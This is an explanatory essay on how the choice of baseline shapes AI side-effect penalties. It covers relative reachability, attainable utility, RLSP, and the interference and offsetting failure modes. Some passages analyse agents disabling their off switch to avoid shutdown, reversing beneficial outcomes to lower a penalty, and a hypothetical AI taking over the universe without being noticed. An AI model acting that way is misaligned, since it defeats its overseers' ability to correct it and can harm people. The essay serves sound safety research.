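# Choosing the Baseline in AI Side-Effect Penalties: Technical Decision or Value Judgment?

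## Side-effect penalties and why they need a baseline

A side-effect penalty, also called an impact measure, is a term that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes its surroundings more than its task requires. The aim is for the agent to do its task without breaking furniture, deleting files or causing other damage that nobody thought to forbid. To measure change, the designer needs a baseline state of the world to compare with the actual one. Researchers have proposed several baselines, and the same behaviour can receive a large penalty under one and no penalty under another.

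Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

### The agent and its reward

The standard model appears in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each discrete time step $t$, the agent observes the state of its environment, $s_t$, and picks an action, $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means improving the policy so that the agent collects more reward over the long run.

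Because the agent may keep acting forever, designers usually discount later rewards. Delaying a reward by $k$ steps multiplies its weight by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that comes five steps later counts for about 5.9. The value of a state is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from that state onward.

Papers on side effects add one action, the no-op, which stands for doing nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

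Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward the goal, not the method. A chess program should earn reward for winning but not for capturing pieces, because it might otherwise find a way to capture pieces and still lose the game. In the Princeton dissertation *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) still describes the field's central idea as specifying the agent's goal and leaving its behaviour open.

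### What a task reward leaves unprotected

This freedom does no harm in chess, where nothing outside the game is at stake, but it can in a room. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. Going round the vase takes time and knocking it over doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and no list of penalties is ever complete. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives everything else zero value, so an agent that maximises it will sacrifice any amount of everything else for the slightest gain on the task.

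Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues explain in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that designers overlook many of their preferences because the world already satisfies most of them, so they rarely come to mind. They compare this difficulty to the frame problem in logic-based AI. A programmer who specifies what each action changes must also find a way to specify the far more numerous things it leaves unchanged (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Frame Problem*). Logicians have more or less solved this problem with a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is information to the contrary. A side-effect penalty is a rough counterpart for rewards, since it discourages an agent from changing things unless the task reward makes the change worthwhile.

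The literature contains two main reasons for penalizing change as such. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average because the existing state of things may reflect what people want, so accidental changes are more likely to make it worse than better. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, focus on whether designers can still correct their mistakes. Designers can fix a faulty reward after seeing how the agent behaves, but the fix comes too late if a factory robot has already smashed expensive equipment. Turner and colleagues argue that an agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably also stay able to pursue the one its designers should have specified. On both accounts, a penalty on change is a proxy for something else. Amodei and colleagues say that their real concern is harm to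 the interests of others, and that there is no reason to avoid a side effect everyone likes.

A designer also cannot simply forbid irreversible change. Krakovna and colleagues compare two cases in which an agent would, by default, break something irreversibly. In the first, the agent must get from A to B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The agent can spare the vase by taking a slightly longer route. In the second, the agent must make an omelette, which it cannot do without breaking eggs. A ban on all irreversible change would save the vase but also rule out the omelette, even if the designer wanted one.

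### The penalty and its three parts

Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing an agent for changing its environment, and called the penalty an impact regularizer. The crudest version they sketched penalizes the distance between the present state and the initial state. A better one compares the future under the agent's policy with the future under a very passive policy, such as standing still. They noted that standing still may not be passive for a robot holding a heavy box, and proposed another option, which is to compare against a policy already known to be safe, even if it is not very good at the task.

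*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein 2015, generally cited as 2017) is about much more powerful systems. An AI with the goal of filtering spam from one account could achieve it by shutting down the internet. Armstrong and Levinstein gave the AI the utility function $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is the task, $R$ is the penalty for impact and $\mu$ is the penalty's weight. Their baseline was the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on.

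Krakovna and colleagues then took the penalty itself apart. In their version the agent receives at every step

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the agent's action led to and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, treat the penalty as three separate design decisions, and most proposals fit this scheme:

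- The baseline, $s'$, fixes what the actual state is up against.
- The deviation measure, $d$, turns the difference between the two states into a number.
- The scale, $\beta$, sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of deviation.

The scale $\beta$ determines whether the agent avoids breaking the vase but still breaks the eggs. Suppose that walking through the vase saves the agent two steps, each worth 1 unit of reward, and that making an omelette earns 50. Let a broken vase and a few broken eggs each count as a deviation of 0.3, penalized once. With $\beta = 10$, the penalty for either is 3, so the agent walks around the vase and makes the omelette. With $\beta = 5$, the penalty drops to 1.5 and the agent breaks the vase. With $\beta = 200$, it rises to 60 and the agent doesn't make the omelette.

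So the formula doesn't distinguish intended effects from unintended ones. The broken eggs count as damage, just as a broken vase does, and the cook breaks them because the reward for the task outweighs the penalty. A large enough reward would outweigh the penalty for any other damage too, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper bound on $u$ but not on $R$.

The trade-off between safety and usefulness also appears in agents built on language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), researchers studied agents that do each other favours, some of which harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. This penalty is simpler than the general formula because the researchers had already decided what counted as harm and penalised it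 directly. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) says that researchers have mostly studied side effects in such agents when evaluating finished systems. *HarvestBench* (2026), for example, measures whether a model will use fuel to avoid killing animals that its instructions never mention.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Simple distance between states is a poor measure of deviation because it depends on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is a constant feature of the room under one description and an endless series of changes under another. Two other measures have become standard, and both are based on what the agent can still do from a given state.

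Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, starts from the ease of getting from one state to another. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state ten certain steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, distance ceases to matter, and only the chance of ever getting there counts.

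An obvious measure would be the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state, $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$. It has a serious defect. One broken vase already makes the return impossible and brings the maximum penalty of 1, so the other ninety-nine vases in the room are free. Relative reachability therefore looks at all states, and averages how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline:

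$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; x_i) - R(s_t; x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are all the possible states of the world. Suppose the world consists of two vases, each either intact or broken, so that it has four possible states, and let $\gamma_r = 1$. If both vases are intact in the baseline, all four states are reachable from it. Breaking one vase makes two states unreachable, a deviation of 0.5, and breaking both makes three unreachable, a deviation of 0.75. Because of the maximum with zero, the agent is never penalized for making new states reachable.

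Attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set $G$ of other reward functions, which need not include the right one and may even be random. For each goal $g$, let $V_g(s)$ be the largest discounted sum of $g$-reward that the agent could collect from state $s$. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use, the measure is

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \big|V_g(s'_t) - V_g(s_t)\big|$$

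Suppose three goals are each worth 10 from the baseline state, and 0, 10 and 9 after the agent's action. The deviation is $(10 + 0 + 1)/3$, or about 3.7.

Because the penalty uses absolute values, the agent is also penalized for becoming more able. Turner and colleagues wanted this so that the penalty would apply to avoiding shutdown. If the designers are about to switch an agent off, hiding from them leaves it more able than submitting would, so a measure that counted only losses would not penalize hiding. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains also discourages desirable changes. The two measures are otherwise closely related. If the agent has one goal for each state, which is to reach that state, and only losses are counted, attainable utility becomes relative reachability under some conditions.

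Turner and colleagues first wrote their penalty as a comparison between taking an action and taking the no-op, which made the baseline part of the definition. Krakovna and colleagues had separated the baseline from the measure, so a designer can keep the measure and change the baseline.

### Compared with what?

Both formulas need two states to produce a number. One might suspect that a better formula could measure change from the current state of the world alone.

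A side-effect penalty needs a baseline because, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, everything an agent does or fails to do physically affects all possible futures. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. Serving biscuits or nothing would also have shaped the future. Meanwhile, the world keeps changing as clocks run, people eat and food spoils. Since no option leaves the future untouched, none is a natural zero, and we can't say how much the agent changed without choosing something to compare against. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, conclude that any notion of low impact needs a "default world" against which to judge an action.

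A possible counterexample is empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much control an agent's actions give it over future states. A designer can compute it from a single state, and Amodei and colleagues considered penalising it. But empowerment measures what an agent could do rather than what it has changed. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, and an agent penalised for empowerment might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. To adapt empowerment to side effects, Krakovna and colleagues suggest penalising the drop in empowerment between the baseline state and the current one, so their version needs a baseline.

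The same need arises outside reinforcement learning. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for putting a price on the risks of agents' actions, an action such as a payment or a database write bears a side effect only if its consequences differ from those of a null action, or of a no-op that the contract identifies. There the parties can write the comparison down and sign it. The designer of a side-effect penalty has to find one on other grounds, and three candidates dominate the literature:

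- The starting-state baseline, $s_0$, is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action only.

Suppose a robot finds a bottle of milk on the counter at nine o'clock and puts it in the fridge, and at noon the milk is still fresh. Under a starting-state baseline, the milk's condition has not changed, because it was also fresh at nine. Under an initial-inaction baseline, the comparison is with a morning in which the robot did nothing and the milk went sour, so the robot has made a difference and continues to be penalized for it. Under a stepwise-inaction baseline, the comparison is with the robot skipping only its last action before noon. The milk would still be fresh in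 that case, so there is no penalty at noon; any penalty applied at nine, when the robot moved the bottle.

These differences affect what agents do. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the starting-state baseline led some agents to stop events they hadn't caused (interference), and the initial inaction baseline led some to undo their own good work (offsetting).

Amodei and colleagues present the passive policy as an attempt to exclude what would have happened anyway and count only the changes attributable to the agent. This treats the choice of baseline as a question about causation. Turner and colleagues instead associate each baseline with an assumption about how the world comes to be favourable to the designers' real goal: the starting state is already favourable, the processes under way at the start will make it so, or processes that include other people keep making it so in response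 to what the agent does. These assumptions are as much about what is worth preserving as about what caused what. This raises the question of whether the facts of causation are enough to pick out one baseline, or whether a designer who picks one has already decided which changes count.

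## Comparing with the starting state

The simplest baseline is the starting state. The agent stores the first state it observes, $s_0$, and compares every later state with it:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s_0)$$

The starting state is an easy baseline to use because it stays the same however long the agent runs, and the agent has already seen it. Both inaction baselines instead require a prediction of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of the environment to make this prediction.

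### Learning to go back

Robotics researchers have a practical reason to care about the starting state, because a robot learns a task by attempting it many times and somebody usually has to put everything back between attempts. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to do this themselves. Each agent learns a forward policy, which is rewarded for doing the task, and a reset policy, which is rewarded for returning to states like those in which the agent began. When the task is to push a puck to a target, for example, the reset reward depends on how close the puck is to its original place.

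The reset policy also limits what the forward policy may do. Before the agent acts, it estimates how much reset reward it could still collect afterwards. If a successful return earns 1 and a failure earns 0, this estimate is the probability of getting back. When the estimate is below a threshold, the agent drops the action and starts resetting. Being able to return to the starting state is therefore a constraint, whereas a large enough task reward can outweigh a side-effect penalty.

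In a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. On the puck task, the agent eventually matched the reward of standard training with half the manual resets. A simulated cheetah learning to run along a cliff needed roughly a tenth as many and ended with a much higher reward, perhaps because it spent less time stuck after falling off. But Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the agent can get back from at least one of the states with the highest task reward, which isn't true when the task is making an omelette. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so it counts breaking a wine glass as no worse than pushing a block out of reach.

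Returning to the start is a sensible aim in these tasks because the puck stays put until the robot pushes it. If nothing changes without the agent, doing nothing for any number of steps leaves the world in $s_0$. The starting-state and initial inaction baselines are then the same state, and the agent causes every departure from it.

### When the world moves by itself

Most environments change on their own. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give the example of a clock in *Conservative Agency*, a version of their paper on attainable utility. An hour after the agent starts, the hands have moved, and a starting-state penalty can count this as damage. If the agent can't affect the clock, this penalty is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't change which action is best. But an agent that can reach the clock can lower its penalty by stopping the hands.

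Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated sushi restaurant. A dish moves one square along a conveyor belt after each of the agent's actions, and a customer eats it if it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there without disturbing the dish or by pushing it off the belt, and both routes take the same number of steps.

Eating the dish is irreversible, so it takes the world further from $s_0$ than moving the dish does. Suppose the deviation is 0.5 for an eaten dish and 0.1 for a dish pushed aside, the penalty applies once, and $\beta = 10$. The route that leaves the dish alone earns $50 - 5 = 45$, and the route through the belt earns $50 - 1 = 49$. The agent therefore pushes the dish aside before the customer can eat it, as agents trained with relative reachability or attainable utility did under this baseline. This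 is interference, where the agent stops something that would have happened without it, only to lower the penalty.

A smaller $\beta$ doesn't solve the problem. The two routes earn the same task reward, so the agent will prefer to take the dish at any $\beta$ above zero. If interfering reduces its task reward, the agent will still interfere whenever $\beta$ times the deviation avoided is greater than the reward lost. The same rule determines whether it walks around a vase. If a broken vase and an eaten dish add equally to the deviation, and two extra steps are enough to prevent either, no value of $\beta$ will make the agent avoid the vase but leave the customer's dish alone.

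If the purpose of a baseline is to separate what the agent caused from what it didn't, the starting state works only where the agent causes every change. Naiff and Goel drop it from their review because so much stagnation doesn't seem desirable to them in the real world.

### The starting state as evidence of what people want

Shah and colleagues offer a better argument for the starting state, one that doesn't depend on who caused later changes. They observe that people have usually been living and working in a place before a robot arrives and have arranged it to suit themselves, so its condition is evidence of what they want.

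In their example, a householder named Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it to spare the vase on the way. Suppose that Alice has crossed the room five times, each time with a choice of two equally quick paths, one of them through the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, it had a 1 in 32 chance of surviving. If she did care, it was almost certain to survive. An intact vase is therefore strong evidence that she cared. A carpet's condition is informative only if footprints would show on it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a pristine carpet, from which a robot can infer that people have been walking around it.

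Shah and colleagues call their algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. It describes Alice's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, and looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the observed state most probable:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Each $\tau$ is a possible past, a sequence of states and actions over the $T$ steps before the robot arrived. The algorithm assumes that Alice nearly always takes an action if it is much better for her than the others, and chooses almost at random if the options are about equally good. It starts with a guess at the weights, calculates how probable each past would be, and adjusts the weights to make $s_0$ more probable, repeating the last two steps until the weights settle. The robot then maximizes a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the task reward,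 $\theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$. Unlike a starting-state penalty, the inferred reward can give some features of $s_0$ a large weight and others none.

Shah and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds, one of them with two different task rewards. They compared RLSP with a robot that followed only the task reward, a robot that was also penalized for departing from the features of $s_0$, and a robot that used relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

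| Desired behaviour | Task reward only | Starting-state penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the door without breaking a vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Also avoid breaking a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harvest apples, with no task reward | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keep the train running, when the task reward includes this | Yes | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Yes |
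| Keep the train running, when the task reward omits this | No | No | No | Yes |
| Spare a vase that was never in Alice's way | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The toy train is the clearest case against the plain starting-state penalty. The robot with that penalty broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, since no preference about it would have helped to explain $s_0$. RLSP didn't interfere in this test, although Krakovna and colleagues expected it to do so in changing environments because it also relies on the starting state. It had a model of how the world moves, so it could distinguish the train's motion from Alice's choices.

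A penalty on change can fail to account for what a person wants. In the battery world, Alice began with two batteries, and when the robot arrived, one was gone and the train was running. RLSP inferred that she wanted the train to run, so the robot delivered the remaining battery. Both penalties counted the delivery as a side effect.

RLSP failed with the last vase because Alice would never have gone near it, so its survival revealed nothing about her wishes. The robot did spare the vase when it treated every possible starting place for Alice as equally likely, since she would have passed it from some of them. When Shah and colleagues assumed too long a past, RLSP could still work out what to avoid, but it became worse at inferring tasks, because someone who has picked two apples in a hundred steps doesn't seem to care much about apples.

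These worlds were small enough for the algorithm to consider every possible past. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots by training neural networks to run events backwards from the observed state. It also tested a much cruder method, which only rewarded the robot for resembling the observed states. This was enough for one task but useless for another. Given ten states from a cheetah running backwards, the crude method scored 12,829 and the full algorithm 7,917, compared with 13,361 for the policy that had produced the states. At balancing a pendulum, the crude method scored 3 out of 1,000 and the full algorithm 335.

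All these experiments start from a state that has already been optimized, by Alice in the gridworlds and by a policy trained on the true reward in the robot experiments. They are good evidence that a robot can recover preferences from such a state, but they don't measure how much of the real world has been arranged by people in this way.

### Whose arrangement?

Lindner and colleagues themselves give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it, so its state is a poor guide to how clean he wants it. A starting-state penalty does no better, since it can count tidying the room as a departure from the baseline.

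Good states can also come about without anyone having arranged them. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but RLSP would not infer this preference because nothing people did put it there. The crude penalty would still discourage a robot from removing the oxygen, just as it protected the vase that was never in Alice's way. But it also protects the bad features of $s_0$. If a pipe bursts an hour before someone switches the robot on, the baseline is a flooded kitchen, and the penalty would discourage the robot from draining it.

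The premise is weakest where people want different things. RLSP assumes that only one person, Alice, has been acting, but Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that in any realistic setting many people act at once and limit what the others can do. In a block of flats, for example, the landlord might control the heating and keep it low. The landlord has optimized this state, but the tenants are cold and would change it if they could. A robot that attributed the whole building to one person might infer that people there like the cold. A robot with a starting-state penalty could lose reward for turning up the heat. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling several people who have different tasks but share preferences about what to leave alone. That might help with vases, but the landlord and the tenants don't share a preference about the temperature.

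Lindner and colleagues, in their review of impact regularizers, trace the approach to the assumption that the environment already suits people, and object that an agent's impact can also be neutral or positive. Inferring preferences doesn't solve this problem, because it introduces what Shah calls a "status quo bias" in his doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. The inferred reward is likely to favour the observed state strongly, so the robot usually needs other evidence of what people want before it will change anything. The best defence of the starting state is therefore a claim about value. It holds where $s_0$ is good for the people whose preferences count, and facts about what the agent caused can't establish that.

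### Comparing with the current state

A variant of this baseline replaces the starting state $s_0$ in the formula with the current state $s_t$, so at each step the agent compares the state its action leads to with the state it is in now. Earlier changes then stop adding to the penalty. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the empty belt is part of the baseline. But the agent still receives a penalty on the step when the customer eats, so it has a reason to take the dish away just before.

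The variant came up in the comments on Krakovna's LessWrong post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). adamShimi gave the example of a moving car that will hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. If the baseline is doing nothing, the collision is the default and braking counts as the change. Compared with the present, in which the pedestrian is alive, the collision is the bigger change. Turner replied that he liked this baseline a lot, but that it gives an agent strong incentives to avoid shutdown.

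His objection follows from what attainable utility measures. Suppose the agent could earn 10 on each of its auxiliary goals while it is running, and nothing once it is off. If it lets its designers switch it off, the deviation from the present is 10. If it disables the switch, its abilities don't change and the deviation is 0. With $\beta = 1$, the agent scores higher by disabling the switch as long as doing so reduces its task reward by less than 10. Penalizing gains in ability as well as losses was supposed to prevent this, but it only works if the baseline is a world in which the agent does nothing and the designers switch it off. The problem also depends on measuring the agent's own abilities. A measure that tracked only vases and pedestrians would change little when the agent was switched off.

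The stored starting state raises the same worry, since the agent was running then too, but experiments have produced different results. Turner and colleagues found that their starting-state agent disabled its off switch unless the penalty's weight was above 1. In a similar test by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent left the switch alone under all their starting-state penalties, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Krakovna's team tuned the weight separately for each penalty, trying values up to 300, so the results may differ partly because of how heavily each team penalized change.

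## Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted

The starting-state baseline fails in a changing world because it never changes. An obvious fix is to compare the actual world at each moment with the world as it would be at that moment if the agent had never acted. The clock's hands then advance in both worlds, so the agent gains nothing by stopping them. Researchers have defined the hypothetical world in two ways.

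### An AI that nobody managed to switch on

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI is running with one in which it was never turned on. In their set-up, the signal that turns the AI on travels along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write $X$ for the event that the signal gets through and $\neg X$ for the event that it doesn't. The AI has a low impact if the future given $X$ is much like the future given $\neg X$.

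The wire is there because a probability conditional on $\neg X$ is undefined if $X$ is certain. The chance of failure can be as small as the designers like, since $P(\cdot \mid \neg X)$ describes the world in which the wire fails, however rarely that happens. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, a 2013 blog post, Armstrong had made the two possibilities diverge in the future instead. One AI writes the code for a second, and half an hour later a random process determines, with equal probability, whether the second AI receives it. The first AI can then compare two futures without imagining a past in which it was off.

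Two worlds that differ in one event will soon differ in the position of almost every atom, so Armstrong and Levinstein describe each world by a long list of coarse variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or billions of these, so that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, the penalty is

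$$R = \max_{w}\,\big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

The list must leave out anything that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. It can include the whole county's consumption, provided the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

Armstrong and Levinstein give an example in which a voter's breakfast tips a close election. The formula can be applied here with a single variable, whether Alice wins. Suppose the AI expects her to win with probability 0.5 if it stays off and 0.5001 if it serves apricots. Then $R$ is 0.0001, even if the apricots decide the election. If the AI tampers with the count and raises her chance to 0.99, $R$ is 0.49. Armstrong and Levinstein think the breakfast should count as low impact because all sorts of minor effects could have swung such a close vote. Their penalty depends on what the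 AI could predict beforehand, not on what its action turned out to cause.

Taken literally, the formula could miss a drastic change when the list of variables is long. Any complete list of values is extremely improbable in both worlds, so the change might not alter the probability of any single list by much. Comparing the variables one at a time would avoid this, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow softer versions of the formula.

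### An agent that always does nothing

Later work mostly replaces the failed wire with a policy. The agent is present and running, but takes the no-op at every step from the first. Naiff and Goel write this baseline as

$$s'_t = T_\varnothing^{\,t}(s_0)$$

where $T_\varnothing$ is whatever the world does in one step while the agent does nothing, applied $t$ times to the starting state. Only the starting state and the time elapsed matter, and nothing the agent has done since makes any difference. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes a scenario without any action by the agent as the usual baseline in this literature.

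The two versions can give different results because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent's presence alone can influence its environment. Suppose a hospital buys a robot to deliver medicines and the nurses stop doing their rounds. If the robot had never been switched on, the nurses would have kept delivering the medicines. If it had been switched on but done nothing, the patients would have gone without until somebody noticed. So a robot that makes its deliveries has hardly any impact on the patients under Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, but a large one under the no-op baseline.

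Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities, while most implementations of the no-op baseline follow one course of events. A conditional probability can reflect what the event it is conditioned on is evidence for, as well as what that event causes. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this and say a designer interested only in causal consequences may prefer a counterfactual. The no-op version is easier to program, but only where a no-op exists. Without one, "switched off" is hard to express as a policy, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*.

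### Why the agent stops interfering

In the sushi restaurant, the customer eats the dish whether or not the agent is there, so the dish is gone from the baseline too. An agent that leaves the dish alone therefore has a deviation of 0 and can't lower it by taking the dish.

The same argument covers any deterministic world, where the same actions always lead to the same results. An agent that does nothing stays in the baseline state, so its penalty is zero at every step, and no other behaviour can have a smaller one. An agent that does act must therefore be acting for the task reward. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues use this to test for interference. They set the task reward to zero and check whether any policy scores better than the baseline policy on the rest of the reward.

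Their own method rewards the agent for staying able to do tasks it might be given next, each of which is to reach some state. Without a baseline, the method fails the test in a world with only two states, which by default moves from the first to the second and can't return. An agent that blocks the move can still reach both states. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent will block it unless the second state is at least ten times as likely as the first to be the next goal.

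To fix this, they add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. If the real agent needs $n$ steps to reach a goal and the reference agent needs $n'$, the reward for that goal is $\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$ in a deterministic world. Suppose the reference agent needs five steps and $\gamma = 0.9$. A real agent that needs eight steps gets 0.43, and one that needs either five or three gets 0.59. If the reference agent can never reach the goal because the customer has eaten the sushi, the reward is 0 whatever the real agent does, so the real agent has no reason to save the dish for a later task.

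Krakovna and colleagues justify the baseline by arguing that doing nothing may lead to bad outcomes, but the agent doesn't cause them, so they aren't its side effects. Krakovna, who posts on LessWrong as Vika, gave the same answer to a reader who asked whether it should matter if the default is good or bad. She wrote that if nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

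This baseline works well for filtering out changes with other causes, but it also treats everything the agent caused as a departure, including the result its designers built it to achieve.

### Collecting the reward and undoing the work

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will fall off the end and break unless the agent takes it off the belt, which earns a reward of 50. In the world where the agent never acted, the vase breaks, so an agent that saves it deviates from the baseline for as long as the vase stays whole. After collecting the reward, the agent can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

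Suppose the penalty is 2 for each step on which the saved vase counts as a deviation. If the agent leaves the vase in safety for the remaining 18 steps, it scores $50 - 36 = 14$. If it puts the vase back and the deviation lasts only three steps, it scores $50 - 6 = 44$. No penalty weight above zero makes the agent rescue the vase and then leave it alone. A lower weight narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it, and at a weight more than about eight times as high, the agent won't touch the vase at all.

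The trouble arises because the agent receives the reward once but the penalty at every later step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) gives this repeated penalty as a reason for choosing the stepwise baseline. Whether the rescue is penalized also depends on the deviation measure. If the measure counts only lost possibilities and ignores how long it takes to reach them, the rescue incurs no penalty, because the agent could always put the vase back, and so there is nothing to offset. A measure that also counts gains penalizes the rescue.

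Lindner and colleagues trace offsetting to the way people write rewards. A designer rewards a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt, but wants the task done for its consequences, such as the vase staying unbroken. Designers rarely think to reward every such consequence. The ones they leave out earn no reward, but the penalty still counts them as changes.

The consequences can be far worse than a broken vase. Suppose an AI must cure cancer with as little impact as possible, and the yearly number of deaths is among the variables it tracks. The cure lowers that number below its level in the baseline world, which has no cure. Once the AI has earned its reward, it could return to the baseline by causing as many deaths as the cure prevents. A longer list of variables, which was supposed to make Armstrong and Levinstein's AI safer, gives it more consequences to cancel,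 such as patients feeling better and hospitals losing income.

A reader of *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* suggested that an AI might make the paperclip it was asked for and then take over the universe so carefully that nobody found out and acted differently. Armstrong replied that the penalty depends on the differences the AI itself can predict, so a secret takeover would still count. The reader thought the AI might get away with it if the measured difference were small enough.

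Offsetting becomes more dangerous with time. Naiff and Goel observe that an agent may have changed a great deal before anyone gave it a penalty, or because some other incentive outweighed the penalty. Under this baseline, the agent then lowers its penalty by reversing those changes as far as possible, whatever harm the reversal does. If a robot built a footbridge ten years ago, people may since have bought houses and opened shops on the far side, but the robot would still be penalized for leaving the bridge up because the baseline has no bridge.

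### Undoing that people want

An agent should sometimes undo its own effects. People expect someone who opens a door to close it, and a cleaner who moves the chairs to put them back. Krakovna's post gives the example of a car that accelerates along a straight road to reach its destination, then keeps rolling at a constant speed towards a red light and a pedestrian unless it brakes. Stopping at the light offsets the car's own acceleration. The initial inaction baseline encourages the car to stop, because the pedestrian would have crossed safely if the car had never started moving.

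Krakovna and colleagues conclude that whether offsetting an effect is desirable depends on whether the effect is part of the task's objective. The vase's survival is a task effect, a consequence that is part of the reason for having the task done. The danger to the pedestrian is a by-product of getting to the destination. The initial inaction baseline encourages the agent to undo both, so Krakovna and colleagues propose using the task reward to distinguish them.

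Naiff and Goel suggest that limiting how far ahead the agent plans might help. The agent would still close the door behind it but would have no reason to demolish an old bridge. They accept that some bad offsetting would remain within the planning window, but think it may not do too much harm. That depends on the task. In the vase example, the agent puts the vase back on the belt within a few steps, so even a short window could allow it.

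Lindner and colleagues look for the distinction in the environment's causal structure. If the task is to reach a goal state, a designer with a causal graph can find all the effects of that state, forbid the agent to tamper with those effects, and allow offsetting everywhere else. They leave open how to extend this to tasks in which the agent earns reward gradually and there is no single goal state.

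Even for a task with a clear goal, the graph may not be enough to show which effects the AI should preserve. If the cancer drug passes through patients into rivers and kills fish, the dead fish and the patients' longer lives are both effects of the treatment. A rule that protected every effect of achieving the goal would stop the AI from cleaning the rivers.

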